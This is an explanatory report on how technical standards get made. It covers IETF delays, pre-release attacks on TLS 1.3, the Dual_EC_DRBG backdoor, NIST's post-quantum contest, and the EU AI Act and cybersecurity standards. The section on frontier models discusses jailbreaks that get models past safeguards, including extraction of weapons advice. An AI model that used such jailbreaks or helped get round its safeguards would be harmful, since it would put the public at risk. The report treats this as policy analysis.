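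Simcoe suspected that companies had started fighting over whose technology would become the standard. He measured commercial interest by the private sector's share of the email domains on each group's mailing list, which he called the "suit-to-beard" ratio. Groups with many company engineers might also be slow because their technical problems are harder, so he used the IETF's informational and experimental documents as a comparison group. These go through the same process but don't receive the IETF's endorsement, so companies have little reason to delay them.

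Each additional percentage point of private-sector participation delayed standards by 7.8 days compared with the unendorsed documents. Participation rose by about 30 points over the period, which implies a delay of almost eight months for a typical standard. The estimate was 5.4 days when Simcoe compared documents from the same working group, and 12.3 days when he corrected for authors moving controversial drafts off the standards track. The effect was largest for applications and data transport, where companies were releasing new products, and weaker for the older protocols underneath.

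The study does not show that the extra time was wasted. In earlier versions of the paper, Simcoe found that slower standards attracted more citations. Companies may have improved the drafts by arguing over them, or they may have argued most about the most important drafts.

Farrell and Simcoe (2011), in *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*, model this kind of dispute as a war of attrition, in which each side holds out until the other gives up. A sponsor with a better proposal has more reason to hold out, so the committee can learn something about a proposal's quality from its sponsor's persistence, but waiting for one side to give up delays the standard. They find that a neutral party who can break deadlocks may improve the outcome even without knowing which proposal is better. The IETF has no such referee, though its chairs can come close when they declare consensus over objections.

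### How researchers attacked TLS 1.3 before its release

Transport Layer Security (TLS) encrypts the traffic between a browser and a website. The IETF published version 1.2 in August 2008. Researchers then found attacks on the protocol and its older versions, including BEAST in 2011, Lucky Thirteen in 2013 and Logjam in 2015, and each time engineers had to patch software already in use. The cryptographers Kenneth Paterson and Thyla van der Merwe described this as a cycle of design, release, break and patch.

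The working group wanted researchers to try to break TLS 1.3 before its release. Eric Rescorla of Mozilla edited the text in public, starting with a draft in April 2014. Academics built mathematical models of successive drafts, and companies tried the drafts on live traffic. In February 2016 the academics and companies met to compare results at a workshop called "TLS 1.3 Ready or Not".

In one of these analyses, Cas Cremers, van der Merwe and two colleagues modelled the tenth draft in Tamarin, a program that searches for sequences of messages that would violate a protocol's security goals. They included a feature the working group planned to add, which let users prove their identity partway through a connection. Tamarin found a way for an attacker to impersonate the user. The working group confirmed the problem and changed the design. No product depended on the feature yet, so nobody had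 to install a patch.

The IETF published TLS 1.3 on 10 August 2018, after its 28th numbered draft. By Simcoe's measure it took about 1,430 days, nearly twice the average in his study. The academic work accounts for only part of that time. The group had a nearly finished text by early 2017, but when Google turned the new version on in Chrome, some connections failed because companies and schools had installed security boxes that inspected traffic and rejected anything unfamiliar. The working group spent much of 2017 working out how to get past these boxes, and eventually made the opening messages of TLS 1.3 look like those of TLS 1.2.

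Banks also objected to TLS 1.3, which requires a new key for each session. Older versions allowed a server to protect every session with one long-lasting key, so a bank that kept a copy could decrypt and monitor its internal traffic. A thief who stole the key could do the same with years of recorded messages. In 2016 a financial industry group asked the IETF to keep the old option, and the working group refused. Supporters of monitoring took the idea to the European body ETSI, which published its own variant in late 2018. The IETF avoided weakening its protocol, but it couldn't stop companies from turning to another standards body.

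Chrome and Firefox adopted the finished TLS 1.3 standard by October 2018. In 2019, Nir Drucker and Shay Gueron described an attack that makes a device connect to itself instead of to the partner with which it shares a secret key. The attack requires an unusual configuration, and the earlier security proofs missed it because they assumed that the two ends of a connection were different parties. TLS 1.3 has not since needed the repeated emergency patching that older versions did.

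### Dual_EC_DRBG and the curve seeds

Encryption keys have to be unpredictable, so cryptographic software needs a good random number generator. In June 2006 NIST published a standard with four approved generators. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency that both breaks foreign codes and protects the government's own.

Dual_EC_DRBG uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. Multiplying such a point by a number is easy, but working backwards from the result to the number is infeasible on an ordinary computer. In each round, the generator does the following:

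1. It derives a number r from its secret internal state.
2. It calculates rQ and outputs most of that point's horizontal coordinate, leaving out 16 bits.
3. It calculates rP and uses its horizontal coordinate as the next secret state.

If whoever chose the points knows a number d for which P = dQ, they can take an output and try the roughly 65,000 possibilities for the missing bits until they find rQ. Multiplying by d gives d(rQ) = r(dQ) = rP, the next secret state. They can then predict everything the generator will produce. Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft presented this attack at a cryptography conference in August 2007. They did not accuse anyone of knowing d, and nobody outside the NSA could check whether the agency knew d.

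NIST left Dual_EC_DRBG in its standard for another six years before advising against its use. It did so within days of newspaper reports in September 2013, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had worked to put weaknesses into encryption standards. NIST removed the generator from a draft revision in April 2014 and published the final version in June 2015, almost eight years after the conference talk. By contrast, the first products with a stopgap for WEP passed their tests 20 months after the key-recovery attack on WEP. The response to WEP seems to have been faster because any engineer could run that attack, while the attack on Dual_EC_DRBG needed a secret that outsiders could not prove existed.

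Companies relied on the generator in the meantime. Reuters reported in December 2013 that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make the generator the default in a software toolkit. RSA denied that it had knowingly weakened its products. In 2015 Juniper Networks discovered that an intruder had tampered with its firewalls, which used Dual_EC_DRBG with Juniper's own Q. Outside researchers found that the intruder had replaced that Q, apparently to read customers' traffic.

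Suspicion spread to other standards that the NSA had influenced. In 2000, NIST had published a set of elliptic curves that, according to the cryptography engineer Valsorda, protect much of the web. Their designers derived some of each curve's parameters by hashing an arbitrary number, called a seed. Hashing scrambles its input, so nobody could pick a weak curve and work back to a seed. But somebody who knew of a secret class of weak curves could have tried many seeds until one produced a weak curve. The NSA had supplied the seeds without explaining where they came from. Its employee Jerry Solinas reportedly generated them in 1997. *Bounty to Recover NIST's Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Schneier, 2023) repeats a story that he hashed a phrase and later forgot it.

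On 16 October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins*, that an internal Claude model had taken under half an hour to trace the seeds to an ordinary random number generator started from the clock, not to a phrase. Filippo Valsorda, who had offered a bounty for the answer three years earlier, reproduced the result in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026). The finding makes a backdoor in the curves much less plausible. Cryptographers had spent years arguing about curves that were probably sound, and the NSA could have prevented this with a note in 1997 explaining where the seeds came from.

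In 2014 an outside panel reviewing NIST's work recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers so that it could consult the NSA without having to defer to it. NIST ran its next major project largely in public.

### The post-quantum competition

A large enough quantum computer could break the public-key encryption and digital signatures that the internet uses today. Nobody has built one, but an eavesdropper can record traffic now and decrypt it later if someone does. In December 2016 NIST invited cryptographers worldwide to submit replacements and then attack each other's submissions.

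| Date | Step | Candidates |
|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | First round begins | 69 |
| January 2019 | Second round begins | 26 |
| July 2020 | Third round begins | 7 finalists and 8 alternates |
| July 2022 | NIST announces its choices | 4 selected, 4 kept for further study |
| August 2023 | NIST publishes draft standards | 3 |
| August 2024 | NIST publishes final standards | 3 |

NIST's post-quantum competition took almost eight years from the call for algorithms to the final standards. Teams from universities and companies designed the algorithms, and NIST's staff chose among them and wrote the standards. NIST accepted advice from anyone but did not need the losing teams to agree, so no team could delay the outcome by holding out.

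NIST had also defined its security criteria before it saw any designs. Its call for proposals set out five levels of strength, each tied to a known problem. A scheme met the lowest level if breaking it was at least as hard as finding a 128-bit AES key by trying every possibility. A researcher who found an attack that needed less computation had shown that the scheme failed, and its designers could not reply that the attack was unrealistic or that NIST had meant something else.

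Several candidates failed in this way, two of them very late. Rainbow, a signature scheme, was a finalist when Ward Beullens of IBM showed in February 2022 that he could recover a key at its lowest strength level in about 53 hours on a laptop. SIKE, an encryption scheme based on an idea from 2011, was among the four that NIST kept for further study in July 2022. Later that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven broke its smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core. If NIST had rushed to finish in 2021, it might have standardised Rainbow.

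Some companies began switching before the standards were final. In April 2024, Chrome turned on a post-quantum method for agreeing on encryption keys, combined with a conventional one in case the new method failed. By October 2025, more than half of the human web traffic reaching Cloudflare, which carries a large share of all web traffic, used post-quantum key agreement. As with TLS 1.3, a few browser makers and network operators could upgrade most users without asking them to do anything.

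Other parts of the migration are slower. Digital signatures are harder to replace because post-quantum signatures are much larger and browsers, websites and certificate authorities all have to change together. EU governments agreed in 2025 that member states should begin the transition by the end of 2026 and protect their high-risk uses by the end of 2030. IEEE still lists P802.11bt, the amendment that will add post-quantum methods to Wi-Fi, as a current project.

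NIST is still looking for better signatures in a separate contest, and nine candidates reached its third round in May 2026, according to The Hacker News (2026). Two months later, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened one of them, HAWK. The Next Web's *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms* reports that Claude halved HAWK's effective key strength in 60 hours, at a cost of about $100,000. Because each bit of strength doubles an attacker's work, halving the number of bits cuts that work by far more than half. Cryptographers had been studying HAWK in the contest since 2023, and no production system used it.

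AI could therefore shorten the longest part of such a competition, the wait to see whether anyone finds an attack. It could also break schemes already in use, which standards bodies would then need to replace much faster than IEEE has removed WEP.

### Applying this to frontier models

Recovering a WEP key proved that the encryption had failed. A jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards, is also easy to demonstrate. But testers find jailbreaks for nearly every model, and developers release the models anyway, so a single jailbreak can't define failure. A standard would have to state in advance how much effort an attack must take, or how much dangerous help a model may give. NIST could compare its post-quantum candidates with AES, which cryptographers had studied for almost two decades, but frontier models have no comparable reference point.

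Publicly sharing attacks, which helped improve TLS 1.3, would carry more risk with frontier AI. The attack found with Tamarin applied to a feature that nobody was using, but a technique for extracting weapons advice from an unreleased model might work just as well on public models. Testers would therefore have to keep some results confidential, leaving outsiders with less evidence for judging whether the committee had set the right threshold.

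Outdated versions should cause less trouble for AI than old equipment did for Wi-Fi, at least when models run on the developer's own servers, because the developer can change the safeguards for every user in a day. A model with downloadable weights is more like an old router, because the developer can't force anyone to stop using the original version.

Simcoe's estimate may not carry over directly, since he studied standards in which one company's design could win and its rivals had to adapt, whereas safety requirements impose costs on every developer. But a company would spend almost nothing extra to meet a requirement for a test it already runs, so each will presumably argue for its own test. A regulator could settle such disputes as NIST did, but it would need enough experts to judge the tests for itself. Otherwise it would depend on the developers much as NIST depended on the NSA in 2006.

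## The EU standards for high-risk AI systems

The AI Act's main duties for high-risk AI systems were due to start in August 2026 for listed uses such as recruitment. JTC 21, the CEN and CENELEC committee that writes the Act's standards, was supposed to finish them more than a year earlier. By August 2026 it had published one standard, which the Commission had not yet cited, and the EU had postponed the duties.

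High-risk systems ought to be easier to standardise than frontier models. A program that ranks job applications, for example, has one purpose. Its developer can list the main ways it could harm applicants, and a tester can measure how often it misjudges people whose qualifications are already known. If European committees struggle to keep up with high-risk systems, they will probably struggle more with general-purpose models.

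### Five years to the first standard

CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21 in June 2021, two months after the Commission proposed the AI Act. Its first finished standard for the Act, EN 18286, covers quality management, the procedures a company uses to make sure its products meet requirements.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 May 2023 | The Commission requests standards on ten subjects by 30 April 2025 |
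| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| September 2024 | CEN and CENELEC report significant delays |
| February 2025 | The Commission reviews all the drafts |
| 23 June 2025 | The Commission issues an amended request with a deadline of 31 August 2025 |
| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC adopt emergency measures, and EN 18286 goes to public enquiry |
| June 2026 | The formal vote on EN 18286 closes |
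| July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt and publish EN 18286 |
| 14 October 2026 | EN 18286 takes legal effect through citation |

Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, dates the adoption of EN 18286 to 12 July 2026. That was almost 38 months after the first request, and citation took another three months. This pace is ordinary for standards committees. ISO's new rules allow a project 36 months just to reach the approval stage, and the second edition of IEC 61508 took about a decade. The Commission's timetable was unusually short, allowing 23 months for JTC 21 to finish standards on all ten subjects.

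JTC 21 also had to start work while the law was still changing. The Commission based its first request on its own proposal for the AI Act, a year before Parliament and the member states' governments agreed on the final text. The *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) replaced that request, partly to bring it into line with the Act and partly because CEN and CENELEC had reported delays. It kept the same ten subjects and described them as technically complex and novel.

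The Commission was slow too. It gave notice of the change on 14 January 2025, in its *Draft standardisation request amending implementing decision C(2023)3215* (2025), but took more than five months to adopt the final version. That left only ten weeks before the new deadline. A public enquiry alone normally takes twelve weeks, and no AI Act standard had yet reached that stage, so the Commission must have known that JTC 21 would miss the date. It did tighten its supervision, asking for access to the project plan and for progress reports every three months instead of every six.

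### What was wrong with the drafts

In February 2025, about a dozen European Commission officials read and commented on every draft, using the checklist the Commission applies to finished standards. They came from the AI Office, a standards unit in the same department, and the Commission's Joint Research Centre. The Commission later told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that the main problems concerned how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards related to each other, and their structure and scope.

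The Commission gave no examples in that reply, but in its request it asked that the standards include testing methods and "objectively verifiable criteria" wherever these applied. A clause requiring a developer to make its recruitment program suitably accurate would only repeat the AI Act. To be useful, the clause has to specify which errors to count, on what sample of applicants, and how to decide whether the result is good enough.

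The ten subjects overlap, so the connections between standards matter. Suppose the risk-management standard requires a developer to reduce the risk of unfair rejections and refers to the accuracy standard for a way to measure them. If the accuracy standard provides only an average error rate, a developer can follow both documents without checking whether the program rejects more women than men. The groups writing the standards have to settle such questions together, which takes longer than writing ten separate documents.

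Committees normally settle problems of structure and scope early. The Commission was still finding such problems two months before the original deadline, so JTC 21 was probably well over a year from finishing, whatever voting procedure it used.

Reviewing unfinished drafts at least saved time later. In other fields the Commission had relied on outside consultants, and quality problems often surfaced only when the standards bodies offered a text for citation, which they then had to revise. For AI, the Commission's own staff do the assessment, and seven of its officials are registered as observers in JTC 21. The Commission cited EN 18286 three months after its adoption, which suggests that early involvement helped, though this is only one standard.

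The request also limits how current the standards can be. It defines the "state of the art" as a stage of technical capability that is based on consolidated findings of science and experience and that practitioners accept as good practice. Companies therefore don't have to follow every new research paper, but a committee should also wait until experts broadly agree on a method before requiring it. For new kinds of AI, that agreement may come after the systems are already in use.

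### Why ISO/IEC 42001 was not enough

ISO and IEC had already published an international standard relevant to quality management, ISO/IEC 42001, in December 2023. It is a management-system standard under which organisations that develop or use AI set objectives, assess risks, choose controls, audit their own work and correct what they find. The requirement in Article 17 of the AI Act sounds similar. Providers of high-risk systems (the companies that develop them or sell them under their own name) must have a quality management system.

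In *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, a post on the draft European standard, Adam Leon Smith writes that the AI Office indicated in May 2024 that ISO/IEC 42001 did not fully match Article 17. The European Commission eventually ruled the ISO/IEC standard unsuitable for that article because it found "foundational differences" in what the two texts mean by risk and in what their management systems are for.

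ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and the objectives are the organisation's own. The AI Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with the severity of that harm. Suppose a company's recruitment program marks down applicants over 50. Under ISO's definition, the risk is small if the company doesn't expect this to affect its objectives, for example by driving away customers or provoking a lawsuit. Under the Act's definition, the harm to the applicants counts even if the company loses nothing.

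ISO/IEC 42001 also requires organisations to assess how their AI systems could affect individuals, including those applicants, and society. But it lets each organisation set its own objectives and decide how much risk to accept, whereas Article 17 sets the objective in advance by requiring the provider's system to comply with the Act.

Rejecting ISO/IEC 42001 caused a delay, since the European replacement came out 31 months later, but the decision still looks right. Under a presumption of conformity, authorities would have had to assume that a company met Article 17 because it managed risks to itself well. The amended request allows JTC 21 to build on ISO and IEC standards only where their definitions and aims are consistent with the Act, so the committee can't save much time by adopting international texts unchanged.

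Companies that already follow ISO/IEC 42001 don't have to start again. The draft European standard, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286*, has one annex that matches its clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001 and another that matches them to ISO 9001, the general quality standard that many manufacturers use.

### The emergency measures of October 2025

When the second deadline passed, JTC 21 had not sent any of the requested standards to public enquiry. The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC, which oversee their committees, met on 14–16 October 2025 and adopted a package to speed up the standards' development. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* calls the package exceptional and temporary. The boards wanted the key standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

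The boards asked JTC 21 to form a small drafting group of experts already active in the committee. This group would finish six of the most delayed drafts and send them to the working groups "for information and final comments". The drafts would still go to public enquiry. If the enquiry vote was positive, CEN and CENELEC would skip the formal vote and publish the standards, and JTC 21 would deal with any comments from the enquiry in the next version.

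Some of the committee's members objected to the small group. Experts in a working group normally argue over a text clause by clause, and much of their influence comes from being there when someone proposes the wording. Under the package, they would receive a nearly finished draft, too late to reopen a basic choice without threatening the new timetable. Large companies can probably cope because they can comment on a long document at short notice, but this is harder for a consumer group with one part-time expert. CEN-CENELEC replied that it had consulted the EU-funded groups representing consumers, workers, small businesses and the environment, and that the enquiry remained open to everyone.

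Skipping the formal vote may matter more than the drafting group. Standards bodies often skip this vote when an enquiry produces no technical changes. Here they would skip it even if the comments had revealed technical faults, and publish the text with those faults. If the Commission then cited the standard, companies could rely on the faulty parts until a corrected version replaced them.

For a technology that changes quickly, publishing an imperfect standard could still be better than waiting, provided it is revised soon afterwards. CEN-CENELEC promised that JTC 21 would begin preparing the next version immediately after publication, but set no date for finishing it. After a first edition, the pressure of a legal deadline is gone and many of the experts will want to return to their jobs. IEEE took two decades to remove WEP, a broken form of Wi-Fi encryption, from its standard, which is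 a reason to doubt that the revision will come soon.

EN 18286 went out for enquiry on 30 October 2025, according to *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, a guide by the law firm CMS. It then went through a formal vote instead of taking the shortcut, and the vote closed on 11 June 2026, according to CEN's catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence* (2026). So even the most advanced draft, with most of its problems presumably already solved, needed more than eight months from the start of the enquiry to adoption.

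### What EN 18286 requires

Article 17 lists thirteen things that a provider's quality management system must contain. EN 18286 turns them into mandatory clauses on governance, documentation and evidence, which CMS says a company can implement and an auditor can check. The table groups these duties and gives an example of each for a company that sells a program for ranking job applications.

| Article 17 duty | What the company might do |
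|---|---|
| A strategy for complying with the Act, including when the system changes | Decide who checks whether a new version needs a fresh assessment |
| Procedures for design, development and quality control | Record why the program uses certain details from a CV, and who approved that |
| Tests before, during and after development | Schedule comparisons of error rates between groups of applicants |
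| A list of the technical specifications used, and another means of compliance where standards fall short | Write down its own accuracy test and the reasons for choosing it |
| Data management | Keep track of where the training CVs came from and how staff labelled them |
| Risk management | Identify groups that the program could treat unfairly, and reduce the danger |
| Monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents | Collect complaints from employers and applicants, and alert the authorities when the Act requires it |
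| Communication with authorities and customers, and record-keeping | Keep the documents that an inspector would ask for |
| Resources and accountability | Name the manager responsible for each task |

A provider can scale these procedures to its size, as long as it keeps the rigour the law requires. An annex also describes how to consult interested parties about fundamental rights. The company in the example might consult a trade union or a disability organisation before deciding which errors matter most. Such consultation is uncommon in ordinary quality management, where companies mainly try to satisfy their customers. In this example the customer is the employer, and the applicant has no contract with either the employer or the provider.

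EN 18286 sets no maximum error rate for the product, so an auditor could not use it to fail a recruitment program for being wrong too often. The aviation software standard DO-178 does not set one either, but it at least specifies how thoroughly tests must exercise the software.

EN 18286 is a standard about procedures. Its practical value is that a company can now arrange its internal controls without guessing what an authority will expect. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* makes the larger claim that the standard "changes everything". CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that ANEC, the consumer group, contributed from the beginning and believes the standard strengthens safeguards against unsafe or unfair AI. Those safeguards will depend on the tests that companies choose to include in their procedures.

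Even for Article 17, the presumption of conformity extends only to the duties listed as covered in Annex ZA of EN 18286. Some duties in Article 17 also depend on the rest of the Act. The quality system has to include the risk-management system described in Article 9, for which JTC 21 is writing a separate standard. It must also identify the specifications that the provider uses to meet the technical requirements, and most of those specifications don't yet exist as harmonised standards. A provider can therefore follow EN 18286 in full and still have to decide for itself how to assess risk, what counts as good data and how accurate its product must be, and then defend those choices without a presumption of conformity.

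### The unfinished standards and the postponed law

When EN 18286 came out, the other nine subjects in the request still had no published standard:

| Subject | What the AI Act says | What a standard would have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Reduce risks until what remains is acceptable | How to decide what is acceptable |
| Datasets | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data | Representative of whom, and how closely |
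| Record-keeping | Log events automatically | Which events, in how much detail |
| Transparency | Give users clear information and instructions | Which limitations to disclose |
| Human oversight | Let people understand, override and stop the system | How to test whether people really can |
| Accuracy | Reach an appropriate level | Which measure to use, and perhaps what level |
| Robustness | Withstand errors and faults | Which faults to simulate |
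| Cybersecurity | Resist attempts to manipulate the system | Which attacks to test |
| Conformity assessment | Check the system before sale | How assessors should carry out the check |

The committee finished quality management, the subject that least affects how an AI system behaves. It was also the easiest to write, because ISO 9001 has existed since 1987 and ISO/IEC 42001 provided a recent model for AI. Several of the other subjects involve questions that engineers can't answer alone, such as how large a difference in error rates between men and women is acceptable. The request's introduction describes harmonised standards as "performance-based", but its annex also allows specifications based on processes or methods, so a committee that can't agree on a number can instead require a procedure for choosing one.

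The European Parliament and Council postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties partly because the standards were late. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, cites the late standards as one reason why complying with the Act had become more burdensome than expected. It also cites member states' delays in setting up their authorities and assessment systems. The regulation moved the start of the duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. It was published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, nine days before the first of the old deadlines.

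There was a reasonable case for the postponement. A company that had to comply in August 2026 would have had to guess what eight articles of the Act required in practice, and might have had to redo the work when a standard came out. Small companies would have found this hardest, since they can't afford many lawyers. But the Act's duties don't depend on standards. Companies may prove compliance in other ways, and some will have spent money preparing for August 2026. The delay also leaves people treated unfairly by high-risk systems without the Act's protection for another 16 months.

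The delay also sets an awkward precedent. Companies supply many of JTC 21's experts, and those companies benefit when the duties start later. Even without deliberate stalling, an expert whose employer gains from delay has little reason to compromise quickly. The Commission's November 2025 proposal went further. It would have made the start of the duties depend on the Commission's own decision that standards and other support were available, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest start dates. Fixed dates give the experts less reason to hold out, provided companies believe that the EU will not move the dates again.

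The new timetable leaves little slack. If JTC 21 finishes the remaining standards by the end of 2026, as CEN-CENELEC planned, and the Commission cites each within three months, companies would have about eight months to apply them before December 2027. If the standards come a year late, the duties for listed uses will start without them. The Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027, so the Commission would presumably have to extend it for any standards unfinished by then.

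The regulation also changed what the standards had to cover while JTC 21 was writing them. It narrowed the definition of a safety component, which determines whether AI in some products counts as high-risk. It allows the Commission to limit some of the Act's requirements where another product law gives equal protection. JTC 21 began work in 2021 and has since had to follow a proposal, an adopted law and an amended law.

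### Who drafts the standards

Corporate Europe Observatory's count, in which companies and consultancies supplied 55% of JTC 21's experts, seems to contradict the committee's own survey, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half. Sorting the 143 people in the first count into the survey's categories shows whether both could be true:

| Corporate Europe Observatory's category | People | Likely place in the survey's categories |
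|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | Industry |
| Consultancies | 24 | Industry or independents |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | Academics |
| Civil society | 13 | Civil society |
| Everyone else | 29 | Unclear, perhaps partly public authorities |

Counting everyone in the last row as non-industry, the non-industry groups have at most 65 people (45%) without the consultants and 89 (62%) with them. Both sides could therefore be describing much the same committee. There are enough consultants to account for the gap between the two counts, but the counts covered different people, so this doesn't prove that consultants explain it.

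A consultant may be a retired engineer with no clients, or may attend on behalf of a large developer without saying so publicly. The European Commission says it holds no official statistics. The survey's results are behind a login on the standards bodies' internal platform, so outsiders can't check how the survey defined an independent or how many experts answered.

Headcounts also don't show who leads the work. Small Business Standards, the EU-funded group for small companies, provides the leader of the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The European Trade Union Confederation leads a task group on inclusiveness, which has met monthly since January 2023 and ran the survey. ANEC has experts in every working group. Equinet, a network of equality bodies, and the children's rights group 5Rights also take part. These organisations have a larger role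 than the picture of a committee run by big technology companies would suggest. They still find the work hard to sustain, mainly because it takes years, costs money and requires skills that few of their staff have.

The Commission defends industry's central role. Turning legal duties into specifications takes detailed technical knowledge, much of which is held by the companies that build these systems. Companies will also be the main users of the standards, which would protect nobody if companies couldn't apply them. The Commission warned that applying its expert groups' conflict-of-interest rules to JTC 21 would exclude companies that provide AI systems.

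Critics of industry's weight in AI standard-setting point out that the standards have to protect fundamental rights as well as set technical requirements. Manufacturers and consumers are less likely to agree on how to do that than on how to measure the strength of a bolt. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, observed in the letter that opened her inquiry, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the standards bodies would have to make broad discretionary choices as well as technical ones. *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), a paper by the European consumer organisation BEUC, proposes that EU law list subjects that standards may not decide, including the definition of ethical values and of fundamental rights.

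An engineer at a recruitment-software company knows better than most people how to measure whether a program treats men and women differently, but has no special authority to decide how much difference the law should tolerate. The argument for relying on experts is therefore strong for test methods but weak for thresholds. BEUC's proposal follows this distinction, but leaves the thresholds for somebody else to set. Parliament and the Council wrote "appropriate" and "acceptable" into the AI Act instead of numbers. Unless they or the Commission set the thresholds, either a standards committee will do so or each company will set its own.

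### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman on 16 July 2025. It argued that because the Court of Justice treats harmonised standards as part of EU law, the public should be able to see who writes them. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, give the public access to the minutes and working documents, and ensure a better balance of interests.

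Anjinho opened case 1974/2025/MIK on 26 September 2025. The Commission had earlier told Corporate Europe Observatory that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produce or how. Anjinho found this hard to reconcile with the Court's rulings. She sent the Commission 13 questions and asked to inspect documents, including a list of JTC 21's members and their employers.

The Commission replied on 12 February 2026. It now accepted that it must monitor the drafting closely and check the result, while maintaining that the technical content was the standards bodies' business. It refused to open the process, for three reasons:

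- It said that it did not know who employed the experts.
- It argued that drafts are not yet law, and that disclosing preparatory documents would harm CEN-CENELEC's commercial interests.
- It considered the rules for its own expert groups unsuitable because they would exclude people from AI companies.

The last of these reasons answers only part of the complaint. A rule against conflicts of interest would keep company experts out, but a rule requiring them to state who pays them would not. The commercial argument is also weaker for withholding names than for withholding drafts. CEN's and CENELEC's members sell standards, so free drafts could reduce their sales, but a list of the experts' employers probably wouldn't. A better argument for confidentiality is that experts may compromise more easily when their employers can't read what they conceded. That would justify keeping some minutes confidential,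 but not the names of the experts who take part.

Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, was not satisfied on transparency either. In a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she thanked the Commission for its detailed answers but pointed out that the Court had never decided whether the public interest also requires disclosure of agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting to discuss which legal instruments the Commission could use to make the standards bodies more open.

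Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's case summary, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, gave their standards a meaningful review before approving them, and was working to involve civil society more. She nevertheless stressed that procedures for writing such important texts should be transparent, and suggested ways the Commission could encourage the standards bodies to be more open. Her office announced the outcome two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

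An Ombudsman's suggestions do not bind the Commission, and the Commission can only encourage CEN and CENELEC, which are private organisations with their own rules. The inquiry pushed the Commission to acknowledge its responsibility for overseeing the work and to explain publicly how it reviews the drafts. But the inquiry lasted 14 months, and when it ended, EN 18286 had been in legal force for six weeks. Any new openness will come too late for that standard and, if JTC 21 keeps to its timetable, for most of the others.

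## EU cybersecurity standards that ran late, and the proposed remedies

Before late standards delayed the AI Act, they had led the EU to postpone cybersecurity rules for wireless devices by a year. Standards for a much larger law, the Cyber Resilience Act, have also fallen behind their original timetable. Because engineers agree more about what makes a router secure than about what makes a recruitment program fair, the cybersecurity standards are a better test of how fast the European process can go when fewer questions are political.

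### Radio equipment and EN 18031

The Radio Equipment Directive of 2014 covers almost everything that sends or receives radio signals, including phones, baby monitors and smartwatches. In January 2022 the Commission published a regulation activating three dormant requirements in the directive from 1 August 2024. Connected devices would have to avoid harming networks, protect personal data and guard against fraud. The directive describes each requirement in about a sentence, so manufacturers needed a standard specifying what to build.

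The Commission requested standards from CEN and CENELEC in August 2022, with a deadline of 30 September 2023. When they needed longer, the Commission extended the deadline to 30 June 2024 and postponed the rules to 1 August 2025. CEN and CENELEC published the three-part EN 18031 in August 2024, two years after the request.

A product can fail EN 18031 but not EN 18286, the first AI Act standard. For each security function, such as logging in or installing updates, an assessor uses a decision tree to check the manufacturer's documents, reaches a verdict of pass, fail or not applicable, and then tests the device. With limited exceptions, the device must contain no publicly known vulnerability that an attacker could exploit. Researchers add to the public lists of vulnerabilities every day, so this requirement keeps up with new attacks without the committee revising the standard.

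The Commission cited all three parts of EN 18031 in January 2025, but with restrictions. The main restriction concerns passwords. The standard has rules for preset and user-chosen passwords, but it also lets manufacturers give users the option of having no password. The Commission decided that a device offering this option gets no presumption of conformity for the login requirement.

Suppose a company sells a baby monitor that parents can set up without a password. The monitor follows EN 18031 as the committee agreed it, but because of the restriction, the company can't rely on the standard to show that the monitor is legal. The directive lets manufacturers assess their own products against these requirements only if they apply cited standards in full. The company must therefore either make the password compulsory or pay for an examination by a notified body, an independent organisation that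 governments authorise to check products. If it chooses the examination, it has to pay even if the monitor turns out to be secure.

Two more restrictions apply to narrower groups of products. For toys and childcare devices, some of the access rules give a presumption of conformity only if a parent or guardian controls access. For devices that handle money, the Commission rejected the criteria for secure updates because it thought none of the listed methods, such as a digital signature, was enough on its own.

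Restrictions like these let the Commission reject a weak clause without sending back the whole standard, which could have added another year of delay, but they don't let it write a better clause. A maker of payment devices learned from the decision that the update criteria were inadequate, but not what would be adequate. If a committee sent the Commission a frontier-model standard with good rules on incident reporting and a weak test for weapons knowledge, the Commission could cite the rules and exclude the test, leaving developers with no agreed test for the more dangerous risk.

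### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in October 2024, extends cybersecurity duties from radio equipment to nearly all hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. Manufacturers have to design products securely, fix vulnerabilities and provide security updates. Most duties start on 11 December 2027. Under the Act's preamble, the Commission should repeal or amend the 2022 radio rules to avoid overlap, so EN 18031 may serve its original purpose for little more than two years.

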